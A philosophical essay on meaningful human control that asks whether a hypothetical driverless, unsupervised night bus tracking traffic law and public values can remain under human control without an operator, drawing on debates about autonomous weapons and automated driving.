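# Whether tracking laws and public values can replace operator control in fully autonomous systems

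## What meaningful human control means and what the question is

Meaningful human control is control over a machine that keeps humans morally responsible for what the machine does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and philosophers have since built a theory of it that applies to other machines, especially cars. In this theory, a person can control a machine without steering or even watching it if the machine's behaviour responds to the right human reasons and some human understands the machine and can recognise their responsibility for its effects. Most discussion of the theory concerns machines with an operator, a person such as a driver or commander who directs or supervises the machine while it runs. A machine with no operator would have to respond to reasons from another source, such as traffic law and values that most of the public shares. The question is whether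 humans would still control it.

### From weapons to vehicles

*Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, was one of the earliest calls for meaningful human control. It was a reply to a Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. Ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, but the note described an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data, without human authorisation. The note called this entirely legal so long as the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 objected that somebody always sets a few parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing. It asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The people planning the attack would need adequate information about the target and its surroundings,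 a human operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome.

That exchange already included the dispute about machines that follow the rules. The ministry held that a machine that applied the law correctly needed no further human authority. Article 36 replied that a rule such as proportionality, which forbids civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, requires a moral judgement because it has no fixed threshold for software to detect. In its view, the law has force because people choose to comply when they could do otherwise.

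The phrase then spread more widely than its definition. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people began to drop the words "over individual attacks", and it became unclear whether they meant control over an attack, a weapon or certain functions of a weapon. Diplomats and campaigners still use the phrase. On 18 November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued a statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urging states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

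Most later work starts from the theory that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They noted that the principle had wide support, but that policy-makers and engineers could not derive rules or designs from it because they had no detailed account of what it meant. They saw no reason to confine it to war, since road accidents and medical errors also kill people, and they took automated driving as their first civilian example. One case they had in mind was a 2016 crash in which a driver died because his car, in autonomous mode, mistook a white truck for the sky. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, developed the theory for cars that switch between human and automatic driving. By the time of *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), researchers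 had also applied it to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. More recently, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combined drivers' reports with measures of their behaviour. Both this study and the 2019 paper assume that somebody sits behind the wheel.

These fields share a worry about the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible for it. A law that names a culprit does not easily close this gap. Some kinds of legal liability require only that a person played a causal part, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that blaming a person who lacked these would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Putting a person beside the machine is not enough either. Someone whose whole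 task is to press a button when a light goes on makes a causal difference, but has neither the information nor the options needed for control.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used the philosophy of free will to explain what the button-presser lacks. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their own ordinary actions, which calls the control that responsibility requires "guidance control".

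Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains the idea with a car. A driver steers right, and the car goes right. Unknown to him, the steering is broken and would have sent the car right even if he had tried to turn elsewhere. He cannot make the car go left, so he lacks what Fischer calls regulative control. Yet he guides the car to the right for his own reasons and in the normal way, and the fault plays no part in what happens. Fischer concludes that responsibility depends on how an action actually came about and does not require that the person could have done otherwise.

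Guidance control has two parts. The first is that the mechanism behind the action must respond to reasons. Fischer uses "mechanism" loosely for the way a decision comes about, such as ordinary practical reasoning. The test is to hold the mechanism fixed, imagine a range of situations in which the person has good reason to act differently, and ask whether they would. Nobody passes in every situation, and Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, settle on a moderate standard that is stricter about recognising reasons than about acting on them. For example, someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go out.

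The second part is ownership, which requires that the mechanism be the agent's own. Hypnosis or secret brain stimulation could in principle produce decisions that respond very well to reasons, but the victim would still not be responsible for them. A person makes a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means believing, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility in this sense and cannot use the coin toss as an excuse for the result.

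The account so far concerns a single person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by treating a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They appeal to philosophers who hold that human thinking already extends beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. Both tests then apply to the whole arrangement of people, devices and rules. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) concludes from this that, in teams of humans and drone swarms, no human has to direct every movement of a drone.

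In Fischer's example, the driver has the reasons, owns the mechanism and takes the blame. Once the mechanism includes a machine and the many people around it, one person may have the reasons, another the understanding, and a third may take the blame. Both parts of guidance control therefore need to be restated for a group, as tracking and tracing.

### Tracking

Tracking comes from the idea of responsiveness to reasons. A system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour changes as the relevant human reasons and facts change. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) test whether a system tracks a reason by asking whether it would have behaved differently had the reason been different.

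The conditional form comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan leaves a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal to make coffee. It starts to rain, and the broadcaster fills the time with last year's final between the same players. The fan comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that Federer has won this year. As it happens, he goes on to win. The fan's belief is true and the fan had good grounds for it, but it would have been the same had Federer lost, so Nozick denies that it is knowledge. A belief that tracks the truth satisfies two conditionals:

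- If the thing were so, the person would believe it.
- If the thing were not so, the person would not believe it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the pair to machines in two ways. A targeting system has to track facts, so that it would register children if they were at the target and would not if there were none. It also has to track the reasons of the people who deploy it, so that it calls off the attack when a change in the facts gives them a reason to do so. A system that works by probabilities can qualify without being perfect, and how reliable it must be to count as tracking depends on the purpose.

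Their best-known illustration is a program that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, taken from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on how to explain the predictions of such programs. The program learns from labelled examples and then sorts new pictures without error. However, most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the program detects only the snow. It meets the first conditional for the pictures it has seen but fails the second, because it would also answer "wolf" for a husky in the snow.

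The program's record of correct answers would not reveal this, which helps explain why the 2018 definition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes this to mean that the tracking condition does not hold where nobody can establish that the system responds to the right reasons. The wording supports this strict reading, although it could be objected that the reading confuses a fact about the machine with our evidence for it, since finding out what the snow detector responds to would not make it better or worse. The strict reading also makes practical sense, because people can hardly rely on a responsiveness that nobody can check.

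Good behaviour therefore does not amount to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system which fails to track is outside meaningful human control even when it achieves morally worthy goals. Conversely, a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, has it under meaningful human control and is plainly guilty.

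Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange human reasons on a scale by their distance from a machine's action. Suppose a car steers right. The driver's intention to steer right at this moment is a proximal reason, close to the single action and simple in content. Her plan to get home safely is a distal reason, which explains this turn and every other turn on the journey. Traffic laws and social values are more distal still. A car may respond to every movement of the wheel and pedals yet fail the driver's plan, if it cannot tell that she has stopped paying attention and does nothing to slow down. For this reason, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hold that more human intervention does not always mean more control, and that better automation may serve the driver's distal reasons better than her own driving does. The scale measures only distance from the action, and does not distinguish reasons as facts that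 favour an action from reasons as considerations that move someone to act.

The definition of tracking requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the answer to vary with the system and its circumstances, and legislators are among the candidates.

### Tracing

Tracing is the successor to ownership. Philosophers already used the term for cases such as the drunk driver, who may be unable to control anything when he crashes. We hold him responsible because his condition traces back to his earlier choice to drink, made when he was sober and knew he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, we would hold that person responsible instead.

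With complex machines the trail runs through many people. An airline pilot who must rely on a collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do. But he can check only so much, and he depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he does his part and the design is at fault, responsibility traces to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require at least one human, somewhere in the system's design or use, who satisfies both of the following:

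- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person must both understand the system and recognise their own responsibility for its use. Suppose programmers know exactly where a weapon fails but assume that the commanders answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training. No single person has both pieces of the required understanding, so a responsibility gap opens. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a similar split in semi-automatic cars, where a manufacturer that knows the limits of its system passes responsibility to the driver through terms and conditions, and the driver accepts it while overestimating the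 car. Signing a form does not close the gap, because the theory requires someone with enough knowledge, and enough sense of being responsible, to prevent the harm beforehand. Finding someone to blame afterwards is less important under the theory.

Meaningful human control requires both tracking and tracing. A system that fails tracking resembles a person acting under a phobia or a powerful drug. One that fails tracing resembles a person who has been brainwashed, whose conduct responds to somebody's reasons but not to their own. The 2018 paper does not claim that the two conditions are jointly sufficient. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio come closer when they write that satisfying both gives people a more meaningful kind of control, though they prefer to treat the conditions as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees. So at least the original statement leaves room for a third condition.

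### The night bus

Imagine a bus that runs through the night on a fixed public route with no driver, no attendant, and nobody watching it from a control room. It reliably obeys traffic law and follows accepted road customs, such as letting a car merge from a blocked lane when no rule requires it.

The passengers do not direct the bus. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that a bus or train passenger plans to reach a certain place by a certain time but has no say over the route or the speed. On an ordinary bus, a driver supplies the proximal intentions that the passengers lack. Nobody directs or supervises this bus, so it is an operatorless system and has no operator's intentions to follow. The AI secretary that Baum and colleagues use as their example also works without constant supervision, but it has a principal, one identifiable person who sets its rules in advance and inspects the results.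 The bus instead follows societal and regulatory reasons, the considerations that laws, regulations, social norms and widely shared public values express.

The case is hypothetical, and real driverless vehicles may well fall short of it or have staff in the background. "Reliably" is meant in a strong sense that the snow detector does not meet. If the council lowered the speed limit on one street, the bus would drive more slowly there, and if a custom changed, its behaviour would change too. Assuming that engineers can build such a bus, the remaining question is whether humans would control it.

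The substitution claim is that a system without an operator can be under meaningful human control by tracking societal and regulatory reasons instead of an operator's. Whether this is true of the bus depends on three questions, and answering yes to one does not imply yes to the others.

1. **Does the bus meet the tracking condition?** Its behaviour varies with the content of the rules. Tracking, however, requires it to vary with the reasons of relevant humans, and it is not obvious that a traffic code or a custom is anyone's reason in the required sense. Someone must also be able to demonstrate and verify the responsiveness, and years of safe driving would not by themselves do so.

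2. **Does it meet the tracing condition?** Nothing in the description of the bus settles this. Its engineers might know its weaknesses and suppose that the licensing authority answers for it, while the authority accepts that role and overrates the bus. Then the bus would obey every rule and there would still be a responsibility gap. With a different division of knowledge and duties, the very same bus, driving in the very same way, might meet the condition.

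3. **Does control require a human who is present as well?** Suppose the bus meets both conditions. Some writers on weapons, among them Peter Asaro, insist that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, and someone might ask for a counterpart on the road, a person aboard or at a screen who can step in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think control always requires this, since people can control things from a distance in space and time. But they offer tracking and tracing only as necessary conditions, so a bus that met both would not yet have refuted a critic who demands a human presence.

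## The case that lawmakers and the public can take the operator's place

The claim that lawmakers and the public can take the operator's place starts from the definition of tracking, which does not specify whose reasons a machine should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a machine can be under meaningful human control without always following its operator, provided that it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of other people connected with it, including designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers. They argue that an automated car should always comply with the traffic rules that society sets through its public authorities, and sometimes with unwritten conventions that serve the interests of road users. An individual driver's idiosyncratic view of those conventions may not count.

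A year later, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio went further, writing that people who neither drive nor supervise a vehicle can in principle control it, as long as its designers make it respond to those people's intentions and plans. They name designers, policy-makers and society as a whole. Later writers have read the theory in the same way. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes tracking as a way to uncover the human will behind a system, which may be a legislator's. *CARE Drive* (2026) presents a framework for testing whether AI models that process images and text respond to reasons when they make driving decisions. It applies the tracking condition even where no human takes part in operating the vehicle.

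The role of institutions in the theory is most explicit in a synthesis of work done between 2017 and 2021 by philosophers, psychologists and engineers at Delft University of Technology. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) assume that persons and institutions should remain "ultimately" in control of automated driving, though not necessarily directly. They place the theory between two older ideas of control: an operator's ability to steer a particular device, and a society's ability to steer innovation towards its own long-term interests, a topic that goes back to Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. If control can be of this intermediate kind, someone who never operates a vehicle may still help control it.

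### The argument in steps

None of these papers sets out the substitution claim as a formal argument, but together they supply most of what one needs:

1. A machine is under meaningful human control if it tracks the relevant human reasons and at least one person meets the tracing condition.
2. The relevant reasons need not belong to an operator.
3. Laws, customs and widely shared values express the reasons of human beings, namely lawmakers and the public.
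4. For some machines, these are all the reasons that the machine has to track.
5. A machine can track them while nobody directs or supervises it.
6. Such a machine can therefore be under meaningful human control without an operator, as long as somebody meets the tracing condition.

Suppose the council lowers the speed limit on one street of the night bus's route because residents have complained about noise. The council hasn't given the bus an instruction and may not have thought about it at all. Still, the bus drives more slowly there because residents wanted quiet and the council agreed, and it would not have slowed down if the council had rejected the complaint. On an ordinary bus, a driver would have had to follow the new limit and might have ignored it. The argument is that software can take over the driver's role and the bus will respond to the council's decisions at least as reliably.

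Some of the premises are open to dispute. The first is stronger than the 2018 paper's claim, which is only that tracking and tracing are necessary conditions. The third assumes that a law or a custom is somebody's reason. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that a company, a society or a state can control a machine, but for lack of space they leave aside how a group can have intentions. The fourth premise matters most for the operator, because someone could accept that lawmakers' reasons are relevant to the bus but deny that they are the only relevant ones.

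### Why more automation can mean more control

Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, call the choice between automation and human control a false dichotomy. They argue that control depends on how well a machine's behaviour fits people's reasons, not on the amount of human input. Steering by hand is one way to make a car respond to the driver's reasons, but it also passes on the driver's mistakes.

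Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate this with two invented drivers. Lucy distrusts her car's autopilot and drives herself home through thick fog. A wrecked car she cannot see is blocking her lane. Her own car cuts the engine and swerves gently around the wreck. This overrides her proximal intention, to drive straight on, but serves her distal plan, to get home safely. The car therefore follows her reasons better than it would have by obeying her steering.

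John comes to the same spot with his autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car disconnects the pedals and the steering wheel, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest and get out. It is following a legal duty to rescue, not any plan of John's. On the scale of reasons, that duty lies further from the action than his wish to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating such cars, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

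Automation gives Lucy more control over her car, whereas in John's case it gives lawmakers more control and John less. So the claim that more automation can mean more control must specify whose control. The substitution claim depends on cases like John's, in which the public's reasons prevail. Mecacci and colleagues warn that measures to make people on the road behave as predictably as rule-following machines, such as fitting cars with speed limiters, may shift control to the state or to designers and diminish individual freedom and dignity. The night bus largely avoids this problem because it has no driver to overrule, and passengers on an ordinary bus never chose its speed anyway.

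For the bus, the argument is fairly strong. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report preliminary findings that what drivers intend does not always match what they do, and they ask why an automated system should have to meet a condition that human drivers fail. If a bus driver means to keep to the speed limit but drifts above it, software that stays within it serves both the lawmakers' reasons and the driver's better. But more automation produces more control only if the automation responds better to the relevant reasons, so a bus with the defects of the snow detector would produce less control.

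### How roads, signs and institutions carry reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the bus responds to human reasons when it follows road signs and traffic norms, because these reflect the intentions of the people who designed them, the policy-makers behind them, or even the society that lives by them. They admit that this may seem an odd description, since the sensors detect a red light or a painted line and not a lawmaker's concern for pedestrians. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that rules give people reasons for action because, like plans, rules coordinate their more immediate intentions. The "system" under control includes the road and the legal and political institutions around it, as well as people and devices.

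Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, describe how a reason gets from society into a machine. Public values shape what governments and regulators do. Regulators then set rules for vehicle designers, who build them into the goals and limits of the driving software. Other reasons reach the vehicle through the road itself, by way of its layout, signals and markings. The designers' task can be written as

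reasons of the driving system → human reasons + *b*

The arrow means that the reasons built into the software should approximate people's reasons. The term *b* is a safety margin, such as extra time for a driver to take over, that allows for any mismatch between the two. The night bus has nobody to take over, so it would need a different margin, perhaps a longer distance from the vehicle in front.

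Road design can make up for some of the software's limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. It may still be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane, where it never meets them. Driverless metros already work on this principle. Calvert and colleagues count 64 fully automated metros in 42 cities in 2018, with tracks that keep the trains apart from people and other traffic. Copenhagen has had one since 2002. However, staff in control rooms monitor these trains continuously, so the metros still have operators, and Calvert and colleagues list control centres among the lessons for road vehicles. The metros show that engineers can build a concern for safety into physical infrastructure, but not that the trains could run without supervisors.

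The appeal to roads and institutions also answers the objection that software may not be intelligent enough to track reasons, which seems to require recognising them and noticing when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the software doesn't have to do this itself, because the people in the wider system can supply the responsiveness, as can clever design. A barrier at the edge of a platform keeps people off the track without understanding why they should stay off it. But if people's reasons change, somebody has to move the barrier, so a system that relies on its environment to track reasons responds to new ones only as fast as planners and builders change that environment.

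### Society's reasons as relevant and as sufficient

The texts support the weak claim that society's reasons are among those a machine should track. They less clearly support the strong claim, called the substitution claim, that society's reasons can be enough for tracking when there is no operator.

The 2018 paper clearly supports the weak claim. It allows for control over a machine that does not track its operator or deployer "under all circumstances". This most naturally means that the machine usually follows its operator but sometimes does not, for example when an order would break the law. The strong claim requires a machine that has no operator to follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not exclude such a machine, but this sentence does not describe one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reach a similar position at the end of their discussion of Lucy and John. They conclude that vehicles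 under meaningful human control should respond to some distal reasons of their owners or drivers as well as to some reasons of other people in society, so society's reasons do not replace the driver's.

The later papers come closer to the strong claim. Santoni de Sio and colleagues intend the theory to connect people even with fully autonomous machines, which by definition need no operator. Mecacci and colleagues write that both conditions can hold to a reasonably high degree under full automation, where the design rules out human operation. They add that if tracking succeeds, a policy-maker who regulated a machine's use might count as one of its controllers and be partly responsible for what it does. But in their main example, set at a zebra crossing, the vehicles' occupants may still choose to honk at a pedestrian who deliberately holds up traffic, or to take the wheel and steer around.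 Mecacci and colleagues would also bring back a driver wherever nothing else met the two conditions better.

A scoring table in the 2022 synthesis shows that the operator's position is unsettled. The table assesses tracing on a six-point scale under each of four headings: whether an agent operates the vehicle, how far a human is involved, how well that person understands the system, and how well they understand their own moral responsibility for it. The highest score any agent achieves counts for each heading, but a low score under one heading caps the scores under later ones. If only humans can score, the night bus gets the lowest mark for operation, and its final score can be no higher, however well its engineers understand it. In the worked example, though, the automated driving system itself scores 5 out of 5 for operating a car that can also be driven by hand. If software can earn that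 mark, the bus also passes the first heading, and its result depends on how the people behind it score under the other three. In the example, poor understanding of the system and of moral responsibility reduced the final score to 2 out of 5.

All these papers keep the tracing condition, so none of them claims that a machine's compliance with law and public values is enough for meaningful human control. The strong claim is only about tracking, and it still needs a defence of the fourth premise, that for some machines society's reasons are the only reasons to track.

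One defence is that a machine without an operator cannot fail to track an operator's reasons. This argument is insufficient because it implies that removing a machine's operator would make the machine easier to control. A weapon should not be held to a lower standard because nobody commands it. The first question is whether the machine ought to have an operator, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat this kind of question as a moral one. They write that deciding whose reasons are relevant means deciding which norms and values the machine is supposed to follow.

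A better defence is that, in some systems, public bodies and accepted customs have already settled most of what an operator would otherwise decide. On the night bus, the route and timetable are fixed, the traffic code covers speed and priority, and a driver's personal preferences about any of this would be unwelcome. Passengers may have reasons of their own, such as needing to get off because they are ill. The rules of public transport can provide for that, and if they do, the bus responds to the passenger by following the rules. A private car is a harder case, because its owner has plans that no law contains, and an armed drone is harder still. The strong claim is therefore most plausible for a public service whose purpose and operation the public has already decided.

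### Loose reins

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed their scale of reasons partly because they were dissatisfied with an older account of control. In 1985 the traffic psychologist John Michon divided a driver's work into three levels:

- **Strategic:** planning the trip, including the destination and the route.
- **Tactical:** carrying out manoeuvres such as overtaking.
- **Operational:** steering, braking and accelerating.

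If Michon's model is used as a definition of control, a vehicle is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations. A woman who tells a driverless car to take her home would be in control, since the car carries out her plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this definition is too weak. People would count as in control while holding "very loose reins", when a machine carries out their general plans through processes they do not really understand or control. The machine might then do things they would never have decided to do. The model also applies as easily to software as to people, so software could count as the controller, although it cannot bear responsibility for a crash.

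This complaint seems to apply more strongly still to society, because laws and values lie beyond even the strategic level. The woman in the car chose the journey and knows she is on it, whereas the lawmakers who passed the traffic code may never have heard of the night bus, and few of them could explain how its software turns the code into steering. Also, on the scale of reasons, distal reasons affect behaviour only through more proximal ones. On the night bus, no human has those proximal reasons, and software connects the law to the bus's movements.

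Mecacci and colleagues accept that the causal link between a controller and a highly autonomous machine can be "extremely weak". They reply that control also depends on whether a person's reasons explain what the machine does. This is not enough to answer the complaint, because the woman's plan to go home also explains her car's turns. Explanation alone therefore cannot distinguish the controllers in their theory from those in Michon's.

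A more promising approach is to distinguish how far away a controller is from how closely the machine follows. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention a vehicle on Mars that responds to someone on Earth after a delay of around 14 minutes. The controller is very distant, but the vehicle still turns away from the crater when the controller wants it to. The traffic code specifies speeds, priorities, signals and much else, and changing almost any of its provisions would make the bus drive differently somewhere along the route. The woman's plan determines where the car ends up but little of what it does on the way. By this measure, society is a more distant controller than the woman, but the bus follows society more closely than the car follows her, although society doesn't control what the bus does within the rules.

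Society can also tighten its control over automated systems when it finds that control too loose. Calvert and colleagues describe a case from the United States, where Tesla changed its software at the end of 2020 so that people could play video games on the central screen while the car was moving. The company said the games were for passengers, but nothing stopped drivers from playing while they were supposed to be monitoring the automated driving. After a media outcry, the national road safety regulator opened an investigation in late 2021 that covered more than half a million cars. Within a week or so, Tesla sent out an update that locked the games in moving cars. No driver could have changed so many vehicles at once. However, the correction took about a year and affected only future journeys. It was control over a policy, so it would not satisfy someone who demands control over each separate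 act, as Article 36 did for attacks.

The rest of the complaint concerns understanding, which the theory addresses through its tracing condition. Michon's model has no such condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used it against Roorda's 2016 argument about autonomous weapons. Roorda held that such weapons can remain under sufficient control with no operator at the moment of attack, provided that commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that the controller can be at a distance, but objected that following a procedure does not guarantee that commanders understand the weapon. The same objection would defeat a version of the substitution claim that relied on good traffic laws alone.

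Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave open whether the people whose reasons a machine tracks must also be the people who meet the tracing condition. If they can be different, lawmakers and the public may supply the reasons the bus tracks, while engineers supply the understanding of it that tracing requires. Mecacci and colleagues (2023) are stricter. They want designers to ensure that a system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the knowledge and awareness that tracing requires. Taken literally, this would exclude most voters and probably most legislators.

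The looser version fits the 2018 definition, which requires only one suitable person somewhere in the machine's design or use. It fits less well with the complaint about loose reins, which concerned people whose plans a machine carried out by means they did not understand. If ignorance weakens a passenger's claim to be in control, it should weaken a legislature's too. The best reply is to give the legislature an agent that does understand, such as a licensing authority whose staff know how the bus works, can have its software changed or take it off the road, and accept that they must answer for letting it run. The public's reasons would still govern the bus, but the officials who approve it would take over some of the driver's former work, and the substitution claim would depend on their competence as well as on the bus's obedience to the law.

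## The case that control needs a human who is present

Some writers hold that control requires a human who decides, or can at least intervene, near the time of the action. Officials can change the night bus's software or take it off the road, but only before or after a journey, so none of them would be there to stop it if it did something wrong at three in the morning. Most of these writers had weapons in mind, so their arguments may not all apply to a bus.

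### Who asks for a human, and for which machines

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that use legitimate "in each and every case". He extends the duty from armies to police, border guards, prisons and private security. He suggests that similar arguments might cover automated decisions about other human rights, such as arrest, eviction or the denial of healthcare. But he does not propose a rule for all machines, and he mentions self-driving cars as an example of autonomous systems without objecting to them. He notes that with cruise control and autopilot we still hold the operator responsible for switching the system on or off, which assumes that there is an operator.

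In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, the international lawyer O'Connell argues that a human should decide to kill at or very near the moment of impact. The time gap is critical for her because she thinks people who program a computer months or years before an operation are no longer meaningfully involved in the killing. She is answering Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers who held that humans never leave the decision because they build and program the weapons. Their position resembles the substitution claim, with programmers in place of lawmakers. O'Connell leaves the permitted interval to treaty negotiators and suggests that it could vary with the target. She would also allow more automation in defensive weapons, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, if they operate over a state's own territory or the high seas.

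Article 36 was also writing about weapons when it demanded that a human operator start each attack by a positive action. Even for weapons, governments have not agreed on a standard. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, reports that government experts agreed in August 2018 that humans should remain responsible for decisions on lethal force, but agreed on nothing further.

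*Human-controllable AI* applies the demand to AI in general and varies it with risk. Software may handle routine tasks alone, needs human supervision for tasks of moderate risk, and may only support a human decision where the risk is high, as in surgery or the use of weapons. The paper lists automated driving as an area that involves life safety, and it requires that people be able to reject or change an AI's output on crucial choices in such areas. This requirement seems to cover the night bus, although the paper gives less argument for it than Asaro and O'Connell give for theirs.

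Nyholm (2017) discusses both cars and military robots in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. He argues that most current automated systems do not act independently, because they pursue goals within rules while an authority watches over them and can stop them or take over. Since humans initiate, supervise and manage these machines, he sees fewer responsibility gaps than other philosophers do. He compares two crashes from 2016. When a Google test car hit a bus in California, Google accepted some of the responsibility. When a Tesla driver died three months later, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm asks how to divide responsibility in such cases among the humans who work with the machine.

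This describes present machines and does not imply that a machine without a supervisor would be out of control. But Nyholm's reassurance about responsibility depends on supervision, so it does not extend to the night bus, which is unsupervised unless occasional software updates count as managing it.

These texts provide grounds for four arguments that control needs a human who is present. The arguments are often treated as one, but they do not all support the same kind of presence.

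### The power to stop

One argument is that controlling a thing includes being able to stop it. O'Connell gives the example of an intercontinental missile. A human decides to launch it, but nobody can abort the strike during the many minutes before impact. She thinks a ban on autonomous killing might require states to refit such missiles.

Suppose the night bus closes its doors on a passenger's coat and pulls away. A driver would hear the shouting and brake. A passenger could also stop the bus by pulling an emergency handle, without directing or supervising it. So a person can have the power to stop the bus without being its operator, although on an empty bus nobody would have that power.

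It is also doubtful that the kind of control that matters for responsibility always includes this power. Fischer's driver with the broken steering is responsible for turning right although he could not have turned left. A defender of presence could point out that he is at least at the wheel, acting on his own reasons at that moment, but this shows that he is deciding, not that he could stop the car. O'Connell's missile raises the same difficulty, since she accepts that a human decided to launch it. The lack of an abort switch makes that decision more dangerous, but it is still that person's decision.

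There are good safety reasons to give the bus a handle, and perhaps to give the police a way to stop it from outside. But these reasons do not show that a bus without a handle has no human controller.

### Cases that no rule foresaw

Asaro holds that law is by nature incomplete and needs people to interpret it. He takes the question of when soldiers may attack a civilian who joins in the fighting. Red Cross guidance sets three tests:

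- The civilian's act must be likely to cause harm above a certain threshold.
- It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step.
- It must be designed to help one side in the conflict and hurt the other.

Each test depends on the situation. The same shot may be an act of war or self-defence against a looter, and a soldier has to understand what the people involved are doing and why to tell which it is. Asaro contrasts this with chess, whose rules need no interpretation, and he thinks success at chess is little evidence that a machine could apply the law of war.

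O'Connell argues that control needs a human who is present, even though she thinks it quite possible that computers will come to do what experienced battlefield lawyers do. She doubts that anyone can program conscience or common sense, and she writes that in rare cases a person's conscience may compel them to defy the law.

A man running from an attacker might bang on the door of the night bus between stops, where the rules forbid picking anyone up. Most drivers would open the door, but the driverless bus follows the rule and drives on. The transport authority can add an exception the next day, but that exception won't cover the next unforeseen case.

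One remedy is a general rule that the bus should stop and call for help whenever it meets something unfamiliar. This would work at a flooded underpass, where there is time to wait. But somebody would have to answer the call, as remote staff do for driverless taxis, and the bus would have an operator while that person was directing it. The rule also works only if the software detects that something is unfamiliar. It might classify the man at the door as one more person who has missed the bus.

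A human does not help in every unforeseen case, because some are over in less than a second, before anyone could think about them. The argument therefore supports having a person within reach for situations that last long enough for judgement to make a difference, but it does not show that somebody must watch the whole journey.

### A decision owed to the person affected

Asaro's deepest objection is that autonomous systems deny due process to the people they act against. He understands due process as the right to question a rule, and its use in one's own case, before a human being who can understand the objection. He would therefore reject automated judges however well they performed. Even if a machine could tell civilians from soldiers better than any human, he would have it advise the human who decides.

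This demand differs from the demand for somebody to blame. Defense One (2015), a defence news outlet, pointed out that a state could solve the accountability problem simply by assigning a responsible party, perhaps unfairly. Showing respect for the life at stake would be harder, because on this view it requires reflection that machines cannot give. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues that autonomous weapons could conflict with the humanitarian ethos behind the law of war even if they strictly complied with it. If the same were true on the road, the bus's obedience would not be enough to justify it.

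Heller (2023) replies that such critics compare machines with an ideal human who perceives accurately, reasons well and is unaffected by fear or anger. Decades of psychological research show that real people in combat are not like this, and he expects autonomous weapons to comply with the law better than soldiers do. This is a serious objection to those who want humans to decide because they think humans will decide better. It has less force against Asaro, who argues that no level of performance would settle the matter, and that the allowances we make for people under stress should not become the standard for a decision to kill.

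The argument mostly does not apply to the bus, for another reason. An autonomous weapon selects a person and attacks them, whereas a bus's steering and braking are rarely directed at anyone. If the bus hits a cyclist in fog, nobody decided that the cyclist should be hurt, and the same would be true if a human had been driving. It is also unclear what "each and every case" would mean for a journey made up of thousands of small adjustments.

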